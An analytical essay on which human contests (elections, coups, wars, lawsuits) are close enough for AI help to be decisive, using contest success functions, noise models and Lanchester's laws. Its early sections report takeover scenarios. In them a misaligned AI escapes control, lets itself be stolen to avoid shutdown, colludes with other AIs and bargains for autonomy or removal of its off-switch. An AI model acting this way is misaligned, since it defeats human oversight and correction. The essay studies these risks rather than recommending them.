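# Which human contests are close enough for AI help to be decisive

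## What makes help decisive in a contest

George W. Bush won the 2000 US presidential election by carrying Florida, where he officially beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Almost any small factor, such as the layout of one county's ballot or a slightly better turnout drive, could have reversed the result.

Results this close matter to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Its researchers worry about misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might not have to overpower humanity by itself, because it could help one group of people beat another in exchange for power. This seems most likely to work in a contest, meaning a struggle over a prize that one side wins and the other loses, wholly or mostly, when the rivals are so evenly matched that the AI's help decides who wins.

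### The worry, step by step

When two human sides are about equally strong, help from an AI system can settle the result. One side may accept this help even though it cannot fully trust the AI, because it fears defeat or fears that its rival will accept first. After that side wins, the AI gets something in return, which might be access to computer networks, resources such as money and chips, or autonomy, meaning fewer checks on what it does. This scenario fails if the sides were never close, if both refuse the offer, if the help is too small, or if the winner doesn't give the AI what it was promised.

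Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI takeover, gave a concrete version in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview published by Patel. He supposed that the United States and its allies lead in AI and that the great powers distrust one another. An AI that has escaped its developers' control approaches a lagging government, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It offers the technology to catch up in exchange for infrastructure and workers to build robots or server farms that the AI would control. Shulman granted that trust would be a problem, but the government could immediately check the benefits of some of what it received, and the AI could point out that another government may take the deal instead.

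In Shulman's story, the side that accepts the AI's help is behind. A side that expects to lose has the most reason to accept dangerous help, but it also needs the most help to change the result. The AI can give enough only because Shulman assumes its knowledge is worth about as much as everything else on the planet. A weaker AI would need a closer contest for its help to be decisive.

Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies, but he conceded that the AI might pose as a criminal gang that needed a server farm. Shulman answered that the AI could try many arguments on many governments, and he cited the Spanish conquistadors, who relied mostly on local allies. Neither man had evidence of how a government would respond to such an offer, because no government is known to have received one.

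A government might also take the help without knowing that it has made a bargain. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from early 2026, a misaligned American model called Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down. Agent-4 works on the company's cybersecurity and lets the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. Chinese officials believe they have stolen a tool, but the theft gives Agent-4 computing power, an alibi and an ally in the leading Chinese model. The Chinese company, which began the story more than six months behind, moves ahead of its American rivals.

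This weakens Patel's objection, which assumes that leaders knowingly choose the bargain. The scenario is weak evidence of how likely this is, since its events are invented. Even within the story, the help may not decide the race. The White House orders Agent-4 shut down in late October and the United States falls behind in early November, so part of the change comes from America giving up its own best model.

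### Who expects such alliances and who doubts them

Most of the argument so far concerns a related case, in which humans and one AI work together against other AIs. In the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a July 2025 LessWrong post about a widely read takeover scenario, Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would collude with each other rather than with some human group. A single AI that sided with humans could inform on all the others. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that an AI with two AI rivals might get 80% of all future resources by helping humans defeat them, compared with a third if the three AIs split everything equally.

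Lukas Finnveden thought the AIs were more likely to make deals with each other. He doubted that humans would credibly offer a large share of the future, putting the chance below one half even if such an offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that a few people could make the offer without everyone's consent, that humans have courts and contracts to back their word, and that an AI with modest wants would settle for much less. Thane Ruthenis rejected the whole idea, arguing that humans cannot enforce a deal with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) and that any tool it gave them for checking its good faith would be rigged. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that humans could make such deals but should not, because the AI would probably place no value on keeping its word.

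These objections differ in strength when one human side is trying to beat another. The risk of betrayal by the AI gives people a reason to refuse its help, but they may still accept it. A faction facing defeat next month may discount a betrayal that might come next year, and if it accepts help on that basis, the expected betrayal is part of the danger. Finnveden's doubt about whether the AI would be compensated is a stronger objection, because an AI that expects to be cheated has no reason to help. He added that without a government's support, a few individuals would struggle to give an AI weapons to defend its share or legal rights that others could not later reverse. Contests for control of a government are therefore the natural place to look for decisive AI help, because the winner gains the means to compensate the AI.

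*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with conflicting goals would still do better to conspire with each other than to let humans play them off against one another. If each side in a human contest relied on its own AI, and the two AIs had secretly agreed to cooperate, they could share the gains whichever side won. It would then no longer matter to them whether the contest was close.

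Formal work has mostly left out the human rivals. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (*AI and Society*, July 2025), treats AI and humanity as two parties dividing a pot of resources. It uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. If a side wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side. With even chances and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

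The model extends to an AI that helps one of two human sides. Suppose its help raises that side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. War is now worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the side with the AI and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to its rival. The side with the AI can now refuse any settlement below 0.56, whereas before it would have accepted a little over 0.4. It gains from the help without fighting, so a count of wars decided by AI help would miss some of the effect.

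Goldstein's account of why bargains fail also applies to rewarding an AI for its help, because some concessions themselves change the balance of power. His examples are letting an AI improve itself and removing its off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on either, because even a limited concession shifts some power. Money shifts power less. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* mentions both money and computing time for an AI's favourite tasks as possible rewards for work that people can verify. A side that gives an AI autonomy, or computing power to use as it likes, will face a stronger partner the next time they bargain.

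A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humanity nor AI is likely to act as a single party. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. This answers the objection about AIs but doesn't address divisions among humans. One remedy he suggests is to give AI systems a strong national identity so that they do not unite against humanity. AIs that identify with rival states would then be on opposite sides of human contests.

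### Margin, shift and the kinds of helper

Suppose candidate A would beat candidate B by 1,000 votes in a small election if nobody helped either of them.

- The margin is the distance between winner and loser in whatever decides the contest, such as votes, forces or time. Here it is 1,000 votes.
- A shift is how far a given piece of help moves the margin. An advertisement that turns 200 of A's voters into B's voters shifts it by 400, because A loses 200 and B gains 200.
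- A close contest is one whose result a small change could reverse. A lead of 1,000 is close among ten million voters and comfortable among three thousand.
- Decisive help is help without which the other side would have won. If a helper shifts the margin by 1,500 votes towards B, then B wins by 500 and owes the victory to that help.
- A pivotal helper is one whose choice of side determines who wins. The same helper is pivotal, since B wins by 500 with its support and A wins by 2,500 if it backs A.
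- A useful helper improves a side's chances or lowers its costs without determining who wins. One who can shift only 400 votes is useful to B, and so is one who makes A's phone calls at a tenth of the usual price.

A pivotal helper does not always give decisive help. When the helper worth 1,500 votes backs A, its help is not decisive, because A would have won anyway. A still has good reason to pay the helper, since it could go to B. In a very close contest, many helpers can be decisive at once. Anyone who brought Bush 600 Florida votes he would otherwise have lacked gave him decisive help, and a good many people and groups probably did.

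### Three questions that people run together

Claims that AI could "tip the balance" often mix three questions: whether the contest was close, whether the help was large enough to reverse the outcome, and whether anyone knew this in time to bargain over it.

A claim that a contest is close should specify whether it describes expectations beforehand or the eventual result. The last polls before the 1980 US presidential election suggested a fairly tight race, but Ronald Reagan won by almost ten points. In 2016 most forecasters thought Hillary Clinton was a clear favourite, but fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the result. A little help could have reversed the outcome in 2016 but not in 1980.

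Help is large enough to be decisive only if it shifts the result by more than the margin, with both measured in the same units. An AI may write excellent speeches and still move too few votes to change who wins. When Patel suggested that AI propaganda could destroy a country's morale, Shulman was cautious. He said that people resist persuasion a good deal, and that propaganda might decide the outcome only as one tool among several.

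A side decides how much to pay for help based on what it believes before the result is known. Whoever brought in those 600 Florida votes could not have charged what the presidency was worth in October, because nobody knew then how few votes would matter. Conversely, a frightened campaign sometimes pays heavily for help in a race that it wins or loses by a wide margin.

The value of help is harder to judge when it comes from an AI. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert an AI's test score into a chance of victory, that AI systems often behave unpredictably in new settings, and that each party has reasons to bluff about its strength. He is writing about a war between AI and humanity, but a general or a campaign manager weighing an AI's offer would have the same trouble. An AI can also gain power without a bargain. In the scenario of the stolen model, Agent-4 gets its computing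 power even though nobody in the Chinese government works out what its help is worth.

### What AI can supply today

By late 2026 AI can supply a side with large amounts of skilled work. It can write persuasive messages in bulk and answer each reader's objections individually. It can write, test and repair programs, and search code for security flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. It can also quickly read and summarise large numbers of documents, and draft plans for people to choose from. A side can't tell from these abilities alone how much the work would shift a vote or a war.

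### Five kinds of contest

That shift depends on what decides the contest. Votes decide elections, under a fixed rule and on a known date, and a candidate who falls one vote short loses the whole office. A coup depends on what soldiers and officials expect each other to do over a few hours or days, since most of them want to end up on the winning side. Civil wars usually go to the side that can keep fighting, which takes money, weapons, recruits and safe refuge over several years. Great-power wars depend on how much military force each side and its allies can produce and replace, and technology makes that force more or less effective. What decides a corporate battle varies with the type of battle. Shareholders decide a hostile takeover, a judge decides a patent suit, and customers and suppliers decide which technical standard survives. An AI that writes persuasive messages could therefore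 matter a great deal in a takeover vote but very little in a war decided by factory output.

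## How a small advantage changes the chance of winning

If an AI makes one side in a contest 10% stronger, that side's chance of winning might rise by two percentage points or by nearly forty, depending on the contest. Economists calculate the effect with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the effort or resources both put in. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews the formulas that economists have applied to wars, elections, lawsuits, patent races and sports.

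### The Tullock function

The most widely used formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how firms and lobbies compete for government favours. If one side has resources *a* and its rival has *b*, the first side wins with probability

*p* = *a*^γ / (*a*^γ + *b*^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. When γ is 0, resources make no difference and each side wins half the time. When γ is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of resources is one ticket. Jia and colleagues explain that some research races work this way. If one laboratory runs 11 equally promising experiments, its rival runs 10, and the best result wins, the first laboratory wins 11 times in 21, or about 52% of the time.

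The richer side's chance of winning is larger than its share of the total resources when γ is above 1, and smaller than that share when γ is below 1. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) call contests "rich-rewarding" if γ is at least 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is less. As γ grows without limit, the richer side's chance of winning approaches 100%, however small its lead.

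A side with a 10% advantage has *a* = 1.1*b*. At γ = 5, 1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61, so that side wins with probability 1.61/2.61, or 62%. The table shows the effect of a 10% boost on a side that starts level with its rival and on one that starts with half its rival's resources.

| γ | Chance of winning, starting level | Chance of winning, starting with half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 52% | 33.3% → 35.5% |
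| 5 | 50% → 62% | 3.0% → 4.8% |
| 20 | 50% → 87% | 0.0001% → 0.0006% |

At any given γ, the boost multiplies the odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by the same factor in both columns. At γ = 5, a 10% boost multiplies them by 1.61, which raises the level side's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. The side with half its rival's resources starts with odds of 1 to 32, so it is still almost certain to lose after the boost and gains only 1.8 points. A favourite with twice its rival's resources gains even less, going from 97.0% to 98.1%, because it would nearly always have won anyway.

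For small boosts, each extra 1% of resources adds about γ × *p* × (1 − *p*) percentage points to the chance of winning, where *p* is the chance before the help. For a given γ, this gain is largest in an even contest, where *p* is one half. At γ = 5, each extra 1% then adds about 1.25 points. A higher γ increases the effect of help in an even contest, but the effect also shrinks faster as the contest becomes less even. At γ = 1, the underdog in the table gains almost as much as the evenly matched side, while at γ = 20 its gain is far too small to notice.

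Sides with equal resources don't always have equal chances, because some contests favour one side from the start, as when a defender holds high ground or the facts support one litigant. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that allows for this by multiplying each side's term by its own constant. If the defender's constant is twice the attacker's and γ = 5, an attacker with equal resources wins one time in three, and needs about 15% more resources than the defender for an even chance. Help raises the attacker's chance of winning most around that point.

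### Adding noise to the margin

The Tullock function gives the chance of an upset but does not explain why upsets happen. A second model starts from noise, meaning everything that affects the result but that neither side can control or predict, such as a storm on polling day or a general's sudden illness.

Suppose a side expects to finish with a margin of *m*, which is negative if it expects to lose. Noise then pushes the final margin up or down by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), so that about two-thirds of results land within σ of the expected margin. The side wins if the final margin is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(*m*/σ). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Help that shifts the margin by δ (delta) therefore produces a gain in win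 probability of

Φ((*m* + δ)/σ) − Φ(*m*/σ)

Take an election in which σ is 3 percentage points of the vote and the help shifts the margin by 0.5 points. If the race is level (*m* = 0), the chance of winning rises from 50% to 56.6%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. If the candidate expects to lose by 6 points, the chance rises from 2.28% to 3.34%, a gain of only 1.1 points. The next table gives the gain from the same half-point shift at other levels of noise.

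| Noise σ | Level (*m* = 0) | Behind by 3 (*m* = −3) | Behind by 6 (*m* = −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The half-point shift changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than half a point, so the gain in win probability is the chance of a loss that narrow. When the sides are level and noise is low, margins cluster around zero and such losses are common. High noise spreads the margins out, so even a level contest usually ends with one side too far ahead for a small shift to change the winner.

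High noise also makes an even contest hard to settle in advance. To raise a side's chance from 50% to 90%, a helper must shift the margin by 1.28σ, which is about 4 points when σ is 3 and about 13 points when σ is 10. An AI that promised victory in the noisier contest probably couldn't deliver it.

For a side that is behind, however, help is more useful when there is some noise. A candidate who trails by 6 points in a race with σ = 1 has no realistic chance of winning, with or without half a point of help. The help adds the most to this candidate's chance of winning, 2.1 percentage points, when σ is about 6, because upsets are then fairly common and results are not too spread out for half a point to matter.

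The two models are closely related. Hao Jia, who co-wrote *Contest functions*, derived the Tullock function by multiplying each side's effort by a random shock instead of adding one. In that derivation, a higher γ means a less noisy contest, which the stronger side wins more reliably.

### Ratios or differences

Under the Tullock function, only the ratio of the two sides' resources matters, so 2 fighters against 1 have the same chance of winning as 2,000 against 1,000. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, considers 1,001 fighters against 1,000, where one extra fighter surely matters less than in a fight of 2 against 1. In some contests, though, the size of the lead matters more than the ratio. A football team one goal up with a minute to play is about as safe at 4–3 as at 1–0.

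For contests of the second sort, Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a function of the difference between the two sides' resources:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*)))

This is the difference form, or logit function, and *k* has the role that γ has in the ratio form. The two forms give similar answers when the sides are close but differ considerably when one side is far behind. If the rival has 100 units and γ = 5, setting *k* = 0.05 makes both curves equally steep when the sides are level. A side with 110 units then wins 62.2% of the time under the difference form and 61.7% under the ratio form. A side with 50 units wins 7.6% of the time under the difference form but only 3.0% under the ratio form.

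Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form. Under this form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits any amount, whereas in practice a country that surrenders often keeps something. He also thought that in war, one more unit should add the most to the chance of winning when an army goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. Under the ratio form this happens too early, at about 92% of the enemy's strength when γ = 5, while under the difference form it happens exactly when the sides are equal.

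He expected the ratio form to fit battles fought in close to ideal conditions, on a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form should fit better where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. These conditions are more typical of a guerrilla war than of a tank battle on open ground. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, likewise hold that additive noise, which underlies the difference form, may be as plausible as multiplicative noise, depending on the application.

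Stergios Skaperdas, who co-wrote *Contest functions*, took a more formal approach to choosing a formula. He started from properties that any reasonable formula should have. For example, more effort should raise a side's chance, and two sides that swap efforts should also swap chances. These properties lead to the ratio form if doubling both sides' efforts leaves the chances unchanged, and to the difference form if adding the same amount to both does. Doubling both armies probably changes little in a large pitched battle. Adding 10,000 votes to both candidates doesn't change who is ahead, so the difference form or the noise model is the more natural choice for an election.

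### Lanchester's laws

A contest success function connects resources to victory without describing the fighting in between. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote during the First World War, modelled the fighting itself. In one of his models, which Hwang sets out, every fighter can fire at any enemy, so each army loses fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

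*A* and *B* are the numbers of fighters each side still has in action, and α and β measure how effective each side's fighters are. Dividing one equation by the other shows that α*A*² − β*B*² stays constant throughout the battle. An army's strength is therefore its fighters' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, a result known as the square law. The number is squared because a larger army does more damage and also spreads the damage it receives among more fighters.

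Suppose 110 fighters meet 100 equally good ones and both sides fight to the end. The constant is 110² − 100² = 2,100, and its square root is about 46. The larger army destroys the smaller one and has about 46 survivors, so its lead grows from 10 fighters to about 46.

Now suppose two sides have 100 fighters each, and one side is 10% more effective. The constant is 1.1 × 100² − 100² = 1,000. Dividing by 1.1 and taking the square root gives about 30 survivors on the better side. Under the square law, 10% more effectiveness helps only as much as about 5% more fighters. This matters for AI because software that improves aim or coordination raises effectiveness without adding soldiers.

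The same improvement barely helps an army that starts with 50 fighters against 100. It still loses, and its enemy ends the battle with 85 survivors instead of 87. An army half the size of its enemy needs fighters who are four times as effective to match it.

Lanchester had another model for fighters who cannot concentrate their fire, for instance because the enemy is hidden. Each army's losses then depend on the numbers on both sides, since a larger hidden force is easier to hit. An army's strength becomes its effectiveness times its number of fighters, which is called the linear law. A small advantage still wins the battle, but the winner loses many more fighters. An army of 110 fighting an equally effective army of 100 finishes with 10 survivors instead of 46.

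In both models the stronger army always wins. Hirshleifer points out that this is the Tullock function as γ approaches infinity, so 101 fighters beat 100 equally good ones every time. In real battles, the stronger army is much less certain to win.

Chance is part of the explanation. Hwang notes that Lanchester's equations approximate a random process, and that the approximation works well for large, unevenly matched armies. It is least reliable for small, even fights, where a little help ought to matter most. If every surviving fighter is equally likely to inflict the next casualty, 110 fighters beat 100 nearly nine times in ten, while 11 beat 10 only about two times in three. The ratio is the same, but luck averages out over more casualties in the larger fight.

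Armies also rarely fight to the last soldier. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports a common belief among military experts that a force generally can't go on fighting after losing more than half its strength. A battle may end earlier if one side panics or runs out of ammunition, and Lanchester's equations don't account for either possibility.

A headcount misses much of an army's strength. Jia and Skaperdas summarise a study by Rotte and Schmidt, who used historians' ratings of battles since 1600 to estimate what helped attackers win. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of victory by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, better intelligence by 26 and surprise by 14. Numbers also mattered. Hindsight probably had some effect on these figures, since the historians knew who had won when they rated leadership and morale. Still, the figures suggest that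 a planner who knew only the size of two armies would often pick the wrong winner, and that an AI that found the enemy's positions could help more than one that supplied a few extra drones.

A war usually consists of many battles, which can make a small advantage count for more. Suppose one side wins each battle with probability 62%, the figure for a 10% advantage at γ = 5. If the battles are independent and the first side to win four wins the war, the side with the advantage wins the war 74% of the time. Repetition has the same effect here as raising γ from 5 to about 11. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives patent litigation and US presidential primaries as other examples of contests that no single win settles.

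A war can also be less predictable than its battles, so commanders who know exactly what it takes to win a battle may still be unsure of winning the war. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner 2012) models a war as a tug-of-war in which the combatant that commits more wins each battle, but neither knows how much the other values winning it. Häfner uses this model to justify the smooth Tullock function for the war as a whole.

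### Counting reversals after the fact

Among contests that are already over, the share that a given amount of help could have reversed is the share whose margins were smaller than the shift that help would have produced.

Imagine 1,000 contests whose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 40 points. Half a point of help to the loser would have reversed about 12 of them, 4 points would have reversed 100, 20 points would have reversed 500, and 40 points would have reversed them all. Now suppose half the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 5 points and the other half between 5 and 40. Half a point of help would then have reversed 50 contests, four times as many as before, while 20 points would have reversed 714, about 1.4 times as many.

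The effect of weak help thus depends heavily on how many margins lie near zero, while the effect of strong help hardly depends on it at all. The same is true when help adds to a side's resources. A 10% increase in strength can bring a side level only if it already has at least 91% of its rival's strength. Doubling its strength is enough if it starts with 50%, and multiplying it by ten is enough if it starts with 10%. As AI help becomes more powerful, contests need not be as close for it to decide them.

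Counts of this kind overstate how often help is decisive, because they are correct only if the helper always backs the side that would otherwise lose. In the evenly matched election with σ = 3, about 13% of results fall within half a point of zero. A helper who has to pick a side beforehand will pick the side that would have won anyway in half of those cases. Its chance of being decisive is therefore 6.6%, exactly the gain in win probability from the noise model.

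Such a count is also much easier to make for elections than for wars. Election officials publish margins in votes, so anyone can compare them with an estimate of how many votes a campaign tool moves. Nobody publishes a war's margin in units that could be compared with the value of better targeting software.

### Why γ and σ are hard to measure

The results above depend heavily on γ and σ, and for most kinds of contest nobody has good estimates of either. Battles are a rare exception. Hwang estimated an exponent of 0.70 for the ratio form from records of 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, and 3.42 from 188 observations from the Second World War. At those values, a 10% advantage gives a 52% chance of victory in the earlier period and 58% in the later one. Both exponents are far below 20, so a 10% advantage was far from decisive in either period.

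The two estimates measure strength differently. The seventeenth-century data are headcounts, while the Second World War data are ratios of combat power, a broader measure of what an army can do. A crude measure of strength makes the link between strength and victory look weaker than it is, so some of the gap may come from how strength was measured. A given disadvantage in strength may also have become more likely to lead to defeat between the two periods.

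Effort is hard to observe in any contest, and it changes as the contest goes on. Jia and colleagues give the example of American professional basketball, where a team with a big lead late in a game often rests its best players, so the final score understates how much better it was. When Jia estimated contest functions from basketball results, he dropped every game in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, as well as games after 31 March, when some teams had little left to play for. Generals who hold back reserves once a battle looks won create the same problem, but historians often can't tell which battles to drop.

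Even good data may not show which formula is right. In the 1960s, two research teams compared the noise model with the logit function on psychological data and reached opposite conclusions. A later survey, cited by Jia and colleagues, concluded that distinguishing them would require an unrealistic amount of data. This matters more to theorists than to people studying close contests, because the formulas differ mainly in the chances they give to long shots.

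Those chances may be higher than a simple formula implies. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a model with a separate allowance for luck to many records of wins and losses. Human and animal social hierarchies tended to have many distinct levels, yet even a clear underdog often had some chance of winning a challenge. In most sports and games, they found little evidence of this extra luck. Applying a value of γ from basketball to a struggle for power would therefore be risky. And if some upsets happen by pure luck, a small boost does not make them more likely.

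### How rivals respond

All these calculations hold the rival's behaviour fixed, but a rival that learns about the help will usually react, most simply by getting the same help. If both sides become 10% stronger, the ratio *a*/*b* doesn't change, and neither does either side's chance of winning. At γ = 5, the first side to adopt an AI has a 62% chance only until the other side catches up. But a side that refuses the help while its rival accepts it has only a 38% chance, so both sides may end up using an AI that improves neither one's chances.

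Rivals may also change how hard they try. Deng and colleagues describe a discouragement effect, in which a lucky early win makes an even contest lopsided. The side that is behind tries less because its prospects are poor, which makes it easier for the leader to win. Help that secures the first battle could therefore be worth more than the same help later.

Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, modelled contests that can end in a tie and found that both players put in less effort when ties become more likely to go to the stronger player. Helping the favourite might have a similar effect, in which case some of the benefit would be saved effort rather than extra wins.

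The weaker side may also decide not to fight at all. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and *k* in the difference form is 0.04. The side that values the prize more spends about 66. Its rival does best by spending nothing and accepting a 6.7% chance of winning, or a 6.7% share if the sides can divide the prize. This never happens under the ratio form, because a side that spends nothing gets nothing if its opponent spends anything. A large enough boost from an AI to one side might likewise lead the other to spend nothing.

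Uncertainty about strength can instead make war more likely. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of the country's resources before the rebels' strength changes by a random amount. Either side can then reject the division and go to war. If the possible change is small, the government offers a share that guarantees peace. Above a certain level of uncertainty, it accepts some risk of war, and further uncertainty increases that risk. AI help whose value nobody can judge in advance could likewise lead two sides to fight when they would have settled if they had known its value.

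## Whether rivals who fight are usually evenly matched

AI help is most likely to be decisive when rivals are evenly matched, but most rivals never fight. A plaintiff with a hopeless case drops it, and a small country usually gives way to a large one. A selection effect therefore distorts the record, which includes only contests that somebody chose to fight. If hopeless contests rarely happen, the contests that do happen might be unusually close. Legal scholars have tested this idea more thoroughly than anyone else.

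### Which lawsuits go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, the line measures how careless the defendant was. The plaintiff wins every case at or beyond the standard and loses the rest, so the facts determine the outcome in advance. But neither party knows exactly where its case lies, so each makes an estimate, with an error that follows a bell curve.

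Let *P*ₚ be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *P*_d the defendant's estimate of the same chance. *J* is the damages at stake, *C* is what a trial costs the two sides together, and *S* is what a settlement costs them. They go to trial if

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

When $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs $20,000 more than settling, a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's.

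Klerman and Lee show in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* why such large disagreements occur mostly near the standard. A plaintiff who thinks the case lies exactly on the standard puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts it at 16%, so they disagree by 34 points and go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, the plaintiff would put the chance at about 2% and the defendant at 0.1%. They would disagree just as much about the facts, but by only 2 points about the chance of winning, so they would settle.

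The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close, with about as many just above the legal standard as just below it. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%, regardless of the legal standard or the strength of the average claim.

The 50% prediction requires both sides to have the same amount at stake and to settle whenever both would prefer some settlement to a trial. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) supplied the formal proofs that the original article lacked. The prediction fails in models where one side knows more than the other. If defendants know whether they are at fault, those at fault accept settlement offers and the rest go to court, where plaintiffs usually lose.

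Klerman and Lee's review gives much more support to selection, meaning that tried cases differ systematically from settled ones, than to the prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials. In a study of medical malpractice claims, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried cases. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. In the thirteenth century, judges stopped honouring settlements in private criminal prosecutions and took jury verdicts in those cases too, and conviction rates in settled and litigated cases differed by 45 percentage points. However, a study of New York cases found almost no selection.

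Nearly all studies of win rates find something other than the 50% that Priest and Klein predicted. Joel Waldfogel found the best support for their prediction: win rates were very close to 50% where about a tenth of cases went to trial, and often far from it where trials were common. Priest and Klein thought that 99% of American cases settled, which would put real courts near the limit where their prediction holds. About two-thirds actually settle, and in many other countries 20% or less do. In the malpractice study, doctors were more likely to go to trial over claims they could expect to win, so the cases that reach trial need not be the close ones.

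### War as a failed settlement

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, using the bargaining model that Goldstein later applied to AI and humanity. In Fearon's example, two evenly matched states must divide $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. War is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

By the same reasoning, states that agree on the odds can also reach a settlement when one is stronger. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth $70 to it and minus $10 to its rival, so both prefer a split that gives the stronger state, say, $80.

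They may fight if they disagree about their chances. If each is certain of victory, each demands at least $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, no split is acceptable to both once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. Similarly, in Priest and Klein's model, a dispute goes to trial only if the disagreement exceeds the cost of fighting as a share of the prize.

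The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed such disagreements to national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon argued that rational leaders can disagree too, because each side knows things about its own forces, plans and allies that the other does not. Talking may not help, because a state can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, which gives its rival reason to doubt its claims.

Secret help from an AI could cause a war in this way. Suppose one of the two evenly matched states secretly obtains an AI that raises its chance of winning to 95%. It now demands at least $75, while its rival still believes the odds are even and holds out for $30. They go to war, and the contest is lopsided even though the rival thought it was close.

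Priest and Klein's reason for expecting close contests therefore applies only partly to war. Two governments that modestly misjudge their relative strength will disagree most about the odds when their armies are nearly equal in strength. A hidden weapon or ally can cause a much larger misjudgement, which can lead to war between very unequal sides.

### What pushes rivals towards parity

Rivals may also become more equal before they fight. Most of the experts Oliver Roeder interviewed for Nautilus' *Why Are US Presidential Elections So Close?* cited the median voter theorem, popularised by the economist Anthony Downs. According to the theorem, two competing parties move towards the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Similarly, two ice cream sellers on a crowded beach can each win customers by moving closer to the other, until both stand in the middle and split the trade.

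The median voter theorem explains why candidates adopt similar platforms better than it explains why elections are close. In 257 Michigan school districts, spending was on average within 3% of what the theorem predicted, but a district can spend what its median voter wants and still hold lopsided elections. If two candidates offer the same policies, voters will choose between them on competence or likeability, and one candidate may be far ahead on both. The 2016 US presidential race was close even though Donald Trump made little effort to move to the centre.

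Money and allies can also narrow a gap, but only if most of the help goes to the side that is behind. Balance-of-power theorists expect this among states, because weaker ones have reason to unite against the strongest. In elections, a donor who wants to change a result will look for a district where a modest sum could do it. If both parties' donors do this, the race becomes more expensive but not necessarily closer. But supporters who want to be on the winning side can turn a small lead into a large one.

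### What keeps fights uneven

Overconfidence can lead a weak side into a fight it will probably lose. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. The officials were strongly overconfident, though two minutes of training improved their judgement. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports the bias among both soldiers and civilians, and among both Americans and non-Americans. The questions covered world affairs in general, such as the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by a given date, so the study does not show how officials would rate their own side in a war.

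In Fearon's example, a state with a 20% chance of winning might believe its chance is 65%. It would demand at least $45, while its rival, which correctly puts its own chance at 80%, would demand at least $60. These demands add up to more than $100, so the states fight a war that the weaker one has an 80% chance of losing.

Rivals who agree about the odds may still fight because of a commitment problem, meaning that at least one side would later have reason to break a peace deal. A state that is ahead today but expects to fall behind may attack now, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Such a war can start even when the attacker's advantage is large. A government that expects its rival to obtain a much better AI next year could have the same motive.

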